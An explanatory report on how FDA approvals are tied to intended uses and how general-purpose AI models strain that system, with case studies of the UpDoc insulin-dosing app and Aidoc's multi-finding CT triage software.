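# Certifying general-purpose AI models for a fixed list of tasks

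## How an approval is tied to a use, and what a general-purpose model changes

A company usually needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a medical product, and the approval covers only the uses it names. A blood test may be approved for one disease but not another, even though the chemistry is identical. The named uses make up the approval's task list, and can be diseases, findings on a scan, drugs or functions of a program.

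Regulators seldom had to consider what older medical software could do outside its approved list of tasks, because a program written to spot irregular heartbeats could do little else. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can do many different tasks because its developers train it on broad data. A company that builds one into an approved product therefore adds many abilities that nobody has validated. Medicine has the longest experience with certifying such products. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has tied approvals to uses since long before today's AI.

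### When software is a medical device

The FDA can regulate software as a medical device only if the software meets the legal definition of one. According to FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, the statute defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article whose purpose is to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Classification depends much more on purpose than on technology. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of a phone app that switches on a small light. An app for lighting up objects in general is not a device, but it becomes one if the maker promotes it to doctors as a lamp for examining patients, even if the code is unchanged. The company behind a medical app is responsible for it, and a smartphone company does not become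 a device manufacturer just because its phones can run the app, so long as it does not market the phones for medical functions.

Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including software solely for administering a health care facility and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Some other software may well meet the definition, but the FDA exercises "enforcement discretion" over it, meaning it does not currently enforce the requirements because the risk to the public is low. The FDA focuses its oversight on functions that could endanger a patient if they failed.

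One product can contain functions of all these kinds, so a maker answers the device question separately for each function in the agency's online questionnaire, which opens with FDA's *Step 1*. This method assumes that the maker can count the functions. The FDA's guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), also allows for products that mix device and non-device functions.

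### Intended use and the evidence for it

An approval is tied to a product's intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. (The EU's AI Act has a similar notion, "intended purpose".) Section 801.4 of the US federal regulations on food and drugs (current text in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent includes claims, advertisements and oral statements, but also the product's design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution, so a maker cannot settle the intended use just by declaring one. The intended use can also change after the first sale, for instance when a distributor sells the product for a different purpose.

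The FDA added the words about design to the regulation in 2021, after a dispute that began in 2015. Some commenters wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence of intended use. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2021), the government's journal of new rules, that sellers could then escape regulation by omitting claims or printing false ones. It could point to many court cases. In one, a shop had sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts labeled "not for human consumption". In another, a glove maker had denied any medical purpose, although its only customer bought the gloves solely for medical use. Design can also be evidence of a use the maker hasn't stated, as when the dimensions of a stent (a tube that holds a passage in the body open) suit a use other than the stated one.

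In the trade press, Medtech Insight's *FDA Widens Scope In Considering Evidence For Off-Label Use* described the rule as a broadening that industry had opposed. The FDA maintained that it had only written down its existing practice. The cases it cites seem to support that position, though a maker who read only the old text would not have seen the word "design."

Other commenters feared that counting design as evidence would discourage products with several possible uses. The FDA answered with the example of a program containing a function that the maker has locked. The agency may not review that function, but the maker must obtain any clearance it needs before unlocking it. This works for conventional software, in which a function is usually a distinct piece of code that can be switched on or off. A general-purpose model has no separate switch for each task, because the same trained network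 summarises an article about a drug and recommends the drug. The maker can instruct, filter or retrain the model so that it avoids a task, but the model may still be able to do it.

The 2021 text also deals with off-label use, which is use of an approved product for a purpose its approval does not name. The FDA generally leaves this to clinicians' professional judgement. The older wording of section 801.4 required a maker who knew that buyers would put a device to an unlisted use to supply labelling for that use. The current text drops this duty, and a firm does not acquire a new intended use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using its device that way. Knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. The protection covers only use by health care providers, so the position is less clear for an app that patients use themselves, where the maker may hold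 a log of every question they type.

### Indications, risk classes and routes to market

An approval's indications for use name the condition, patients and circumstances for which the maker may market the product. A heart-rhythm app's intended use might be to detect irregular beats, and its indications would specify which irregularity and in which patients.

The FDA places each device in one of three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, need no review before sale. Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A maker whose device is of low to moderate risk but has no predicate can request De Novo classification, which creates a new device type. Most class III devices, which are high-risk,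 need premarket approval (PMA), in which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate.

The 510(k) comparison covers uses as well as hardware. If a device's indications differ from the predicate's, eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* requires the applicant to explain why the differences are not critical to the intended use and do not affect safety or effectiveness.

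Makers update software often, but a significant change to a cleared device calls for a new 510(k). The FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that it approves in advance. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the maker can then make the listed changes without applying again. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other modifications can still require a new submission.

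### Why approval is per use

Evidence that a product does one task well may be weak evidence that it does another well, and the harm from an error depends on what people do with the output. Both considerations appear in the decisions collected in FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), a guidance for makers who have clearance for a general use and want to add a specific one.

The FDA had already cleared ultrasound for evaluating soft tissue when an applicant proposed using it to help tell benign from malignant breast lesions. A false negative would matter far more for that purpose, because it could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy. The FDA found the new use not substantially equivalent to the old one. It did accept ultrasound for identifying tendons and nerves, which added no significant risk and only stated in more detail what the images could show.

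Another case involved a laboratory test for Factor VII, a clotting protein. Its general use was to measure the protein in patients with a known or suspected deficiency, a rare genetic disorder. The proposed use was to predict stroke in adults without symptoms. The test would measure the same substance in both groups, but there was little published evidence on what the result meant for stroke, and a worrying result could lead to invasive follow-up. The FDA refused equivalence here as well.

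A test's record in one group does not carry over to another. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a condition and correctly clears 90% of those who do not. In a clinic where half the patients have the condition, a positive result is right nine times in ten. If the test is given to adults of whom only 1% have the condition, and both 90% rates still hold, true positives make up 0.9% of everyone tested and false positives 9.9%, so a positive result is right about one time in twelve.

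The FDA sometimes lets existing evidence support a related use, but someone still has to make the case for that use. It let a test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* add children to its indications because much was already known about such tests at different ages. It also let condoms with a general claim against sexually transmitted disease serve as the predicate for condoms with a claim against HIV, because the mechanism was identical and the possible benefit to public health was large. The FDA guidance sets no fixed rule. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether the specific use brings new risks, whether the medical literature already treats it as part of the general use, and whether the same clinical endpoints can measure both.

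Evaluators have followed a similar logic in testing AI systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how they test a system that does one task. They set aside data with known answers, run the system on it and count the errors. The test has a clear target, it can cover the range of inputs that the system will meet, and other evaluators can repeat it. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of a general-purpose model lack these properties. Developers train such a model on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word, so evaluators turn to benchmarks of general abilities, and scores on these are often only weakly related to performance on a particular real task.

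A maker who puts a general-purpose model into a narrow product seems to regain a specific use to test. If the product is supposed to read one kind of scan, the maker can test it on scans of that kind with known answers. But the maker does not regain the assurance that the system will operate only on the inputs and for the purpose covered by the test.

### What the FDA found hard about general-purpose models

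In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met for two days to discuss devices that use generative AI. The agency's briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), was for discussion and set no policy, but it explains in some detail where the existing method has problems.

Nobody can list everything a foundation model can do. A model trained to find tumour tissue in biopsy images might also work on other tissues and other kinds of image, and the same foundation model could drive a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. A maker can still state a narrow intended use, but it is difficult for the FDA to confirm that the product stays within it. The rest of the procedure depends on that confirmation, because without a well-defined intended use the agency cannot readily judge the product's risk, which it must know to set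 the class and the requirements.

The inputs are open-ended too. Most earlier medical AI took data in a fixed format, but a language model takes free text, and slightly rewording a question can change the answer. The FDA accepts that testing every conceivable input before sale would be unreasonable, so it wants monitoring after sale to partly make up for the limits of that testing.

The device maker usually did not develop the foundation model itself, and it may be unable to find out how the developer trained the model or on what data. The FDA compares this to using off-the-shelf software in a device, where the device maker gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. A change in the underlying model's data could alter the finished device's performance or even affect its intended use. At the time of the meeting, the FDA had never authorised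 an AI device with an "unlocked" model, meaning one that can keep changing in use.

The developer of the foundation model is in roughly the same position as the smartphone company under the FDA's software policy. Both offer a general tool with no medical purpose, and the legal duties fall on whoever builds the medical product. But a phone only runs the medical app, while the foundation model produces the diagnosis or advice. The party with the legal duty may therefore know little about the product's most important component.

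A generative product may also be unable to use the 510(k) route with a conventional program as its predicate, even if both have the same intended use. The FDA thinks the generative product would likely have different technological characteristics that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If so, it would not be substantially equivalent to the predicate, and its maker would need De Novo classification or a PMA.

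The agency suggests that careful prompting, checks on inputs and outputs, and foundation models specific to one topic could allow existing performance tests to be used on some products. It adds that generative AI may be unsuitable for certain purposes. A 2026 discussion paper considers another possibility, testing a model's broad competence.

### The herb app and the visit summary

The paper's more developed example starts from an app that contains no generative AI. A user enters a herb and a drug they want to take together. The app reports whether the literature records an interaction between them and, if so, summarises its type. The FDA's 2022 software policy lists this function among the low-risk ones that the agency does not actively regulate.

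Now the maker replaces the lookup with a generative model and keeps the stated purpose. A user enters a herb and an antidepressant, and the app correctly reports an interaction, which is its listed task. The model then adds that the user should switch to a different combination. This is a treatment recommendation to a particular patient, and the FDA actively oversees software that gives patients such recommendations. The product now does something that belongs under a different level of regulation, even though the maker has not changed its claims.

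The FDA also describes a second failure, in which the app gives false information about the interaction itself. Here the app is still doing a listed task, but doing it badly. According to the agency, such a product may still fall outside the device definition, even though a user who wanted known facts may be getting made-up text. Ordinary accuracy testing would catch many of these errors, but it could easily miss the treatment recommendation, which might even be good advice. To find that, testers have to check what kind of output the app gives, whether or not it is correct.

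The visit summary, which the paper covers in one sentence, is the harder of its two examples. Under the FDA software policy, software that records a conversation between clinician and patient and sends the recording to the patient is not a device. A generative product also writes a summary. Suppose a patient mentions thirst and tiredness, the doctor orders a blood test, and the summary states that the patient has type 2 diabetes, which nobody in the room said. The next doctor who opens the file would read that mistake as a diagnosis.

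A filter could plausibly stop the herb app from recommending treatments, since the app never needs to recommend any. A similar filter on the summariser would block accurate summaries, because the words "type 2 diabetes" may belong in the summary of a different visit. Detecting that the summariser has gone beyond its task requires comparing its summary with the conversation.

It is unclear whether an accident of this sort legally changes a product's intended use. A maker could argue that an error it tried to prevent is poor evidence of its intent. The FDA says only that hallucinations (false content generated by a model) make the bounds of the intended use difficult to understand. It also repeatedly refers to products whose model is "insufficiently controlled". That emphasizes how the maker designed the product, and design has expressly counted as evidence of intended use since 2021.

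### Four ways off the list

A product with a general-purpose model inside can go beyond its task list in four ways. The model can produce an unlisted output without being asked for it, a user can ask for one, the maker can add or market a new use, or an update can change what the product does.

Both of the FDA's examples involve unprompted output. Neither the user nor the maker chose that output, so a legal test based on intent fits it poorly. The practical defences are the maker's controls and testing for unlisted outputs.

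A user who asks the herb app about chest pain is making an out-of-scope request, meaning one for something that is not on the task list. The older app had no field where a user could type that question. A free-text product has to recognise the request and decline it, or the user gets an answer that nobody validated. If the user is a clinician, the result is off-label use by someone trained to judge the answer, but a patient at home may have no way to judge it.

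Existing law works best on the maker's own decisions. One such decision is off-label promotion, in which a maker markets its product for a purpose the approval does not name. This leaves evidence in advertisements and sales material, and the light app shows that it requires no technical change. Unlocking a dormant function or adding a new one is also the maker's decision.

An update can take a product beyond its approved list of tasks even if the label and marketing stay the same. If the device maker made the update, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) may cover it. If the foundation model's developer changed the model, the device maker may not have known in time to describe the change in a plan, and the tests supporting the approval were run on the earlier version.

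A product can gradually grow beyond its approved purpose, which is called scope creep. Users keep asking for something unlisted, the maker sees the requests in its logs, and a later release handles them better. The evidence of what the maker intends then includes the improved release as well as the maker's knowledge of the unlisted use.

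## UpDoc: a language-model product cleared only to give insulin instructions

UpDoc is a phone app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its maker, a California company also called UpDoc, says the app uses large language models. Patients can speak or type to it freely, but the FDA cleared it only to tell them how much insulin to take, following rules that their own clinician has set.

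### What the FDA cleared

The FDA (2025) issued clearance K253281 on 23 December 2025 and published it with a summary prepared for the company. The indications for use start with "medication management" for patients aged 18 or over diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, then narrow this to insulin instructions based on a healthcare provider's treatment plan. Patients log their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin doses, and a glucose meter can also send readings to the app. Clinicians use a web portal to choose one of 14 insulins, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose.

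FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* adds a warning against use in patients with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin. Neither document describes the software checking a patient's diagnosis. UpDoc is available only on prescription, so excluding these patients seems to depend on the prescriber.

The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and shows that the review took 85 days. The predicate was the d-Nav System (K181916), an insulin calculator from Hygieia that the FDA cleared in 2019. According to the clearance summary reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, d-Nav could already send patients a changed dose without the prescriber approving each change. UpDoc's main additions were the conversation, the logging of symptoms and a lock that certain symptoms trigger.

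Some of UpDoc's dose limits are looser than those of d-Nav, an older product. d-Nav caps most dose changes at 20% and raises a dose no more than once a week. UpDoc also has a 20% cap by default, but the clinician can override it, and UpDoc can raise the dose of some insulins as often as every three days.

### Separating the conversation from the calculation

UpDoc's cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. The public documents do not fully explain how the two divide the work, but they state that the cloud software computes insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. The FDA describes the dosing logic as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. A company patent listed in Justia's *Patents Assigned to UpDoc Inc* describes a similar design for telephone calls, in which one component turns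 speech into formatted data and another uses the data to run a configurable protocol. From such sources, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers that the language model probably extracts facts from the conversation and conventional code then calculates the dose.

This design keeps the approved task narrow. A patient can say anything, but the calculator accepts only glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms. Its only outputs are a new dose or an instruction to eat something sweet, check blood sugar, contact the clinician or seek medical attention. Testers can check the dosing rules thoroughly without trying every sentence a patient might say.

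It probably also explains UpDoc's route to market. In 2024 the FDA suggested that a generative product might be unable to use a conventional program as its predicate, but UpDoc used one successfully. Innolitics attributes this to the product's narrow use and fixed clinical core.

The conversation can still affect the dose, because the calculator applies its rule to whatever reading it receives, even a wrong one. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, a normal reading becomes a high one and may lead to an unnecessary dose increase. The dose limits cap the harm from one such mistake, but repeated mistakes could add up. According to Innolitics, the most important risk in the design is that the model may fail to extract the right facts and send them to the right place.

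### One patient's check-ins

Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 20 units of long-acting insulin each evening. The plan adds 2 units if the average of the last three fasting readings is above 130 mg/dL, with no low readings, and allows an increase every three days up to a maximum of 40 units. (These numbers are invented, but UpDoc's settings would seem to permit them.)

One morning the patient says, "I was 162 today, and I took my 20 units last night." The Conversation Service should record a fasting glucose of 162 and a dose of 20. The two previous readings were 155 and 148, so the average of the three is 155. The Clinical Service applies the rule, and the app tells the patient to take 22 units that evening.

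A week later the patient reports feeling shaky and sweaty. The clinician's protocol lists these as symptoms of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) and specifies how the software responds. Depending on the protocol, UpDoc might advise eating something sweet and lower the next dose, or lock and send the patient for medical care. It does not diagnose the cause of the symptoms.

Later still, the patient mentions a swollen calf, which the protocol does not list. The system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, without having to determine whether the swelling is a bruise or a blood clot. According to the company, the lock prevents the app from raising the insulin dose after a patient reports a new symptom.

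### How good a boundary is the lock?

The lock is a sensible default for a dosing product. With it, UpDoc only has to recognise that the patient has reported a symptom that is not on the protocol's list. A more permissive design would have the model judge whether each unlisted symptom matters, which is close to diagnosis and would need its own evidence.

Harmless symptoms also lock the system. Suppose a patient checks in daily and has a 2% chance each day of mentioning a minor unlisted symptom. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one lockout in eight weeks is 1 − 0.98<sup>56</sup>, or about 68%. The true rate could be much higher or lower, and neither FDA document reports how often the system locks. They also do not explain who unlocks it, how long this takes or what the patient should do about insulin in the meantime.

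A long lockout would remove much of the product's benefit, which comes from adjusting the dose more often than clinic visits allow. Patients might also learn to stop mentioning symptoms that seem minor, and some serious ones would then not trigger the lock. Clinicians could reduce needless lockouts by listing more symptoms, but they would have to decide on a safe action for each. Even a common cold would need such a decision, since infections can raise blood sugar.

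The lock also depends on the conversation software identifying the symptom. If a patient mentions chest tightness in passing while reading out a glucose value, the software might record only the number. It might also match an unlisted symptom to a listed one, and the patient could then get a dose change when the system should have locked.

Moreover, the published rule covers only symptoms. A patient could ask whether to double another diabetes drug, or whether a painkiller is safe with insulin. Both requests are out of scope, but the public documents do not explain how the Conversation Service handles them. The narrow calculator would stop such a question from producing an unapproved insulin calculation, but it would not by itself stop the language model from answering. The company needs a separate control to prevent those answers.

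### What the company may change without applying again

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for UpDoc. Its reviewers introduce the plan as having six categories of change, but they list only five:

1. Default settings and clinical definitions. The company may change the target range for fasting glucose, the number of readings in an average, the maximum dose that clinicians can configure and the definitions of symptoms.
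2. Insulin products. It may add newly approved insulins and biosimilars (close copies of existing biological drugs), and update dose ranges to follow clinical guidelines.
3. Dosing features. It may add calculations based on meals, corrections before meals and sliding scales, which set a dose according to the current glucose reading.
4. The user interface. It may add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, or change layouts and colours.
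5. Data input. It may take existing kinds of data from new sources, such as Apple HealthKit or another glucose monitor, and add input modes such as voice commands.

The company's summary also gives the number as five and describes the same categories, so "six" is probably a drafting error.

Every change must stay within the intended use, so the plan could add another insulin but not treatment of type 1 diabetes. The updated software must pass all of its automated tests, which cover individual components, their interaction and functions that worked before the change. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in converting units. Clinical experts review the changes, and the company tests them with users if the risk is high enough.

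The changes must also keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave "core clinical decision-making" unaltered, so a language model could not propose the dose itself. The plan still allows UpDoc to calculate doses in new ways. For example, it allows carbohydrate counting, a fixed formula that was available in d-Nav but not in UpDoc as first cleared. A patient who plans to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams would get 6 units.

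The first category could also change which complaints lock the system. If the company broadens the definition of "hypoglycemia symptoms", a complaint that used to lock the system may lead to a dose change instead. This could be better or worse depending on the symptom, and clinical reviewers would have to catch a bad choice.

Adding a language is a less obvious problem. Translating a button changes only the interface, but to converse in Spanish, the software must also recognise symptoms that patients describe in Spanish. Both the dose and the lock would then depend on that ability. The published test requirements set no accuracy threshold for understanding speech or free text.

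None of the five categories mentions replacing or updating a language model. The company must assess whether a change outside the plan needs a new submission. A supplier's model update could plausibly change which facts reach the calculator without changing any dosing rule.

### The evidence in the file and the Stanford trial

The FDA decision summary lists non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company did no clinical testing, according to its own summary. The reviewers relied on software documentation, including risk analysis and testing across expected uses, and on usability studies with patients and clinicians. They concluded that people could operate the product safely, but did not publish the number of participants or the error rates.

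Neither summary mentions a language model, so the public cannot learn from them which model UpDoc uses or how accurately it records readings and symptoms. The full submission may contain tests of that accuracy, since a public summary leaves out most of the underlying documentation.

Earlier studies of the predicate, d-Nav, give some reason not to demand a new trial of the dosing method. NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing from England's health-guidance body, identified four such studies, including one randomised trial. But d-Nav patients entered data on a keypad or sent it from a meter, so those studies could not test a conversational interface.

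UpDoc's founders ran a trial of a voice program for managing insulin at Stanford University before they started the company. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 39 adults with type 2 diabetes to the voice program or usual care, and for eight weeks followed the 32 who completed enrolment. All of them needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. Patients in the voice group reported their glucose and insulin use each day to an Amazon smart speaker, which told them what dose to take under a protocol their clinician had chosen. The comparison group kept an online log, with reminders from the same kind of speaker, and their clinicians adjusted the insulin as usual.

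| Outcome over eight weeks | Voice program (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients reaching their glucose goal | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Average recorded insulin adherence | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

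Neither group had a severe episode of hypoglycaemia. The 56-point difference in glucose control is large, but its size is uncertain because there were so few patients (95% confidence interval 21 to 91 points). The adherence result is weaker because patients reported their own data, and a blank entry could mean that a patient missed a dose or just didn't record it. Glucose also worsened under usual care, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

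The trial is stronger evidence for frequent, rule-based dose changes than for delivering them by voice. Nayak and colleagues did not compare the speaker with an ordinary app running the same dosing rules, so they could not isolate the effect of the conversation. They also enrolled only people who spoke English.

The tested program was "rules based and deterministic" and ran on Amazon's Alexa platform. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the founders started UpDoc three months after the trial ended, but also describes the trial as evidence for "the technology" in the cleared product. This overstates the trial's relevance because, although the two products share an approach to dosing, the trial cannot show how reliably a language model extracts a glucose reading or detects an unlisted symptom. To measure this, researchers could give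 the cleared product recorded patient conversations with known contents and count the errors.

### Whether UpDoc is the first

UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026, six months after receiving it, as the first for medical software that uses "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). The announcement also covers a wider platform that facilitates lab orders, coordinates with care teams and writes to patients' health records. The clearance does not name those functions, so it does not amount to FDA approval of them. That alone does not make them unlawful, since some may not be device functions.

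The announcement gave no clearance number, and Innolitics initially wondered whether it referred to a newer decision. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) identifies the clearance as K253281. Innolitics also cites 2024 press coverage that UpDoc was using several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but the cleared version may use different ones.

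The US government has given a different account of what the FDA has authorised. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, said the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". MedTech Dive reported the statement in an article about the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper. The article quotes no regulator calling UpDoc the first.

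A definition from 2024 may reconcile the two claims. For its advisory committee, the FDA defined a "GenAI-enabled device" as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. The agency may regard UpDoc's language model as a way to enter data into a dose calculator, and so not count UpDoc as a GenAI-enabled device. It has not publicly confirmed this, and the definition could also cover UpDoc, because patients use the conversation to supply the facts that determine their dose.

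If the FDA takes the narrower view, UpDoc is a weak precedent for products in which a generative model makes the medical judgement. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, attributes the clearance to keeping the model out of the decisions, and expects later companies to let their models make a little more of the decision with each product. UpDoc could not do that under its current change plan, because the dosing logic has to stay deterministic.

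## Aidoc's CT software: one foundation model cleared for a list of findings

UpDoc's approval covers a single task, but Aidoc, a Tel Aviv company, uses one foundation model for eleven tasks and gave the FDA separate test results for each. Its triage software moves suspicious scans up the reading queue and is not approved for diagnosis. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 7 January 2026, under number K252970, for CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis in adults.

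The software runs on a cloud server and selects scans that meet its technical criteria. If it detects a suspected finding on its list, it notifies the clinicians and shows them a small grey preview image with no arrows or outlines, captioned as for prioritisation only. A radiologist still reads every scan in full. The federal regulation on triage software, which Innolitics reproduces, bars such products from pointing to a location in the original image or removing a scan from the queue.

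Aidoc fine-tuned the foundation model (trained it further) to detect the listed findings, then locked it so that it does not change in use. The product is limited by what it can output. Users do not type questions into it, so it cannot receive an out-of-scope request.

### The 11 findings and the evidence for each

Aidoc tested the software on stored scans from six US sites. It used 280 scans for each finding, about half of them positive. Because it used many scans for more than one finding, the study needed only 1,769 different scans. Three senior radiologists set the reference standard. All the scans came from a different period or centre than the training scans.

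In the table, sensitivity is the share of positive scans that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of negative scans that it did not flag. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Finding | Positive scans (of 280) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 146 | 98.6% (95.1–99.8) | 98.5% (94.7–99.8) |
| Abdominal-pelvic abscess | 139 | 95.0% (89.9–98.0) | 95.7% (91.0–98.4) |
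| Appendicitis | 141 | 97.9% (93.9–99.6) | 97.8% (93.8–99.6) |
| Intestinal ischaemia and/or pneumatosis (poor blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall) | 146 | 96.6% (92.2–98.9) | 96.3% (91.5–98.8) |
| Obstructive renal stone | 150 | 94.0% (88.9–97.2) | 96.9% (92.3–99.2) |
| Small bowel obstruction | 154 | 95.5% (90.9–98.2) | 96.0% (91.0–98.7) |
| Large bowel obstruction | 145 | 97.9% (94.1–99.6) | 99.3% (95.9–100) |
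| Spleen injury | 140 | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
| Liver injury | 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
| Kidney injury | 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 99.3% (96.1–100) |
| Pelvic fracture | 143 | 96.5% (92.0–98.9) | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) |

The software had to meet the same criteria for each finding separately. The main goal was an area under the curve above 0.95, meaning that, given a random positive scan and a random negative one, the software rates the positive scan as more suspicious over 95% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity also had to exceed 80%. A good result on spleen injury could not make up for a bad one on renal stones. If the software had failed on renal stones, Aidoc could presumably have dropped that finding and kept the other ten.

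These are strong results for a test of the software alone, but the study did not measure whether radiologists opened urgent scans sooner or whether patients did better. Its closest measure was the time from scan to notification, which averaged 45 seconds. The public summary also does not break accuracy down by scanner make or by whether the patient had received contrast dye, although the clearance covers scans with and without dye.

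### How 11 findings become 14

Aidoc (2026) announced the cleared software as a "comprehensive" product with 14 indications, 11 of them new. Aidoc already had clearance for the other three, which its product page, *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, lists as aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), large aortic aneurysm and intra-abdominal free gas. The software shows all 14 in one worklist.

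A radiologist using that worklist therefore relies on several clearances with different conditions. The aortic dissection clearance, K251406, covers only scans taken with contrast dye. In its supporting study, sensitivity was 92.7% and specificity 92.8% (FDA, 2025), both lower than for any of the 11 newer findings.

K251406, a product that looks for one finding, was also the predicate, or legal basis, for K252970, which looks for 11 others. The FDA accepted Aidoc's argument that the two products had the same intended use because each of the new findings is "independently time-sensitive", as a dissection is.

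The announcement also claims "roughly an order-of-magnitude reduction in false alerts" compared with the best single-condition products. The FDA summary contains no such comparison. It reports an average specificity of 97.6%, which means false flags on 2.4% of negative scans. The dissection software's rate is 7.2%, three times as high, but the two rates are for different findings.

### What it means when there is no flag

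Suppose a patient with acute pancreatitis has an abdominal CT. Pancreatitis is not among the 14 findings, so the software sends no notification about it, even if the foundation model could recognise it, and the radiologist reads the scan in its normal order.

An unflagged scan may contain none of the listed findings, or it may contain one that the software missed, as it missed 9 of the 150 obstructive stones in the study. It may also show something serious that is not on the list, or the software may never have analysed it because the scan did not match the software's criteria. The worklist entry could look the same in all four cases.

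This does little harm if the radiologist treats the scan as unread, as the indications require. The danger is that someone takes the missing flag as a sign that the scan has been checked and can wait. Aidoc's marketing makes this mistake easier. "Comprehensive" and "safety net" are fair descriptions of a long list compared with a short one, but a busy emergency doctor could take them to mean the whole abdomen. (Clinicians have also misread the limits of stroke triage software, which has a much shorter list.)

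Some clearances state the limit explicitly. The indications for BraveCX, a chest X-ray triage product in Innolitics' database, say that it is not meant to direct attention to any anomalies except two named ones. The indications for K252970 list the 11 findings, and readers have to infer that others are excluded. A sentence like BraveCX's would be easy to add, though it would help more on the worklist than in a regulatory document.

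### What a longer list costs

Each added finding gives the software another chance to raise a false flag. If specificity is 98% for each finding and errors are independent, a scan with none of the listed findings has a 0.98<sup>11</sup>, or 80%, chance of getting no false flags from 11 checks. About 20% of such scans would therefore get at least one. With 14 findings, about 25% would.

The study's specificities give a slightly worse result, 24% for the 11. Adding the dissection software at 92.8%, free gas at 94.6% and large aortic aneurysm at 97.2% (Aidoc's figure in a later submission) raises this to 35% for a scan with contrast. Most of the increase comes from the two older detectors, which suggests that the accuracy of each entry matters as much as the number of entries.

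Real errors are not independent, because all 11 detectors share a foundation model and analyze the same image. A blurred scan or unusual anatomy after surgery can cause errors in several at once. Some findings also look alike, so inflammation in the lower right abdomen might set off the detectors for appendicitis, diverticulitis and abscess together.

Errors might cluster in certain kinds of scan. In the FDA summary of Aidoc's separate clearance for free gas, specificity was 97.7% in women and 91.0% in men, and ranged from 90.2% on Siemens scanners to 97.9% on GE scanners. The groups were small and the intervals overlap, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But if the other detectors do worse on the same kinds of scan, their false flags will be concentrated in the same patients.

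With 11 findings at 98% specificity, clean scans get an average of 0.22 false flags each, whether or not the errors coincide, but fewer scans are affected when they do. The share of clean scans with a false flag could be anywhere from 2%, if the errors always coincide and each affected scan gets 11 flags, to 22%, if they never coincide and each gets one. Aidoc could measure the share by running all the detectors on scans that radiologists had confirmed to be clean. The public summary gives results only for each finding separately.

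Aidoc promises on its product page that a case which jumps to the top of the list "most likely belongs there". Whether this is true depends on how common the listed findings are among the patients scanned. If the software falsely flags 20% of clean scans and catches 97% of scans with a listed finding, most flagged scans will have a listed finding only if more than about 17% of all scans do. That rate seems possible among emergency patients with abdominal pain, but less likely for routine outpatient scans, for which Aidoc also markets the product.

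A false flag takes some of the radiologist's attention and makes other patients wait slightly longer. If false flags are common, radiologists may start to ignore the true ones.

The software can run at stricter or looser settings, and the FDA summary reports four alternatives to the default for each finding. Averaging them over the 11 findings, and again assuming independent errors, gives the following:

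| Setting | Average sensitivity | Average specificity | Clean scans with a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3% |

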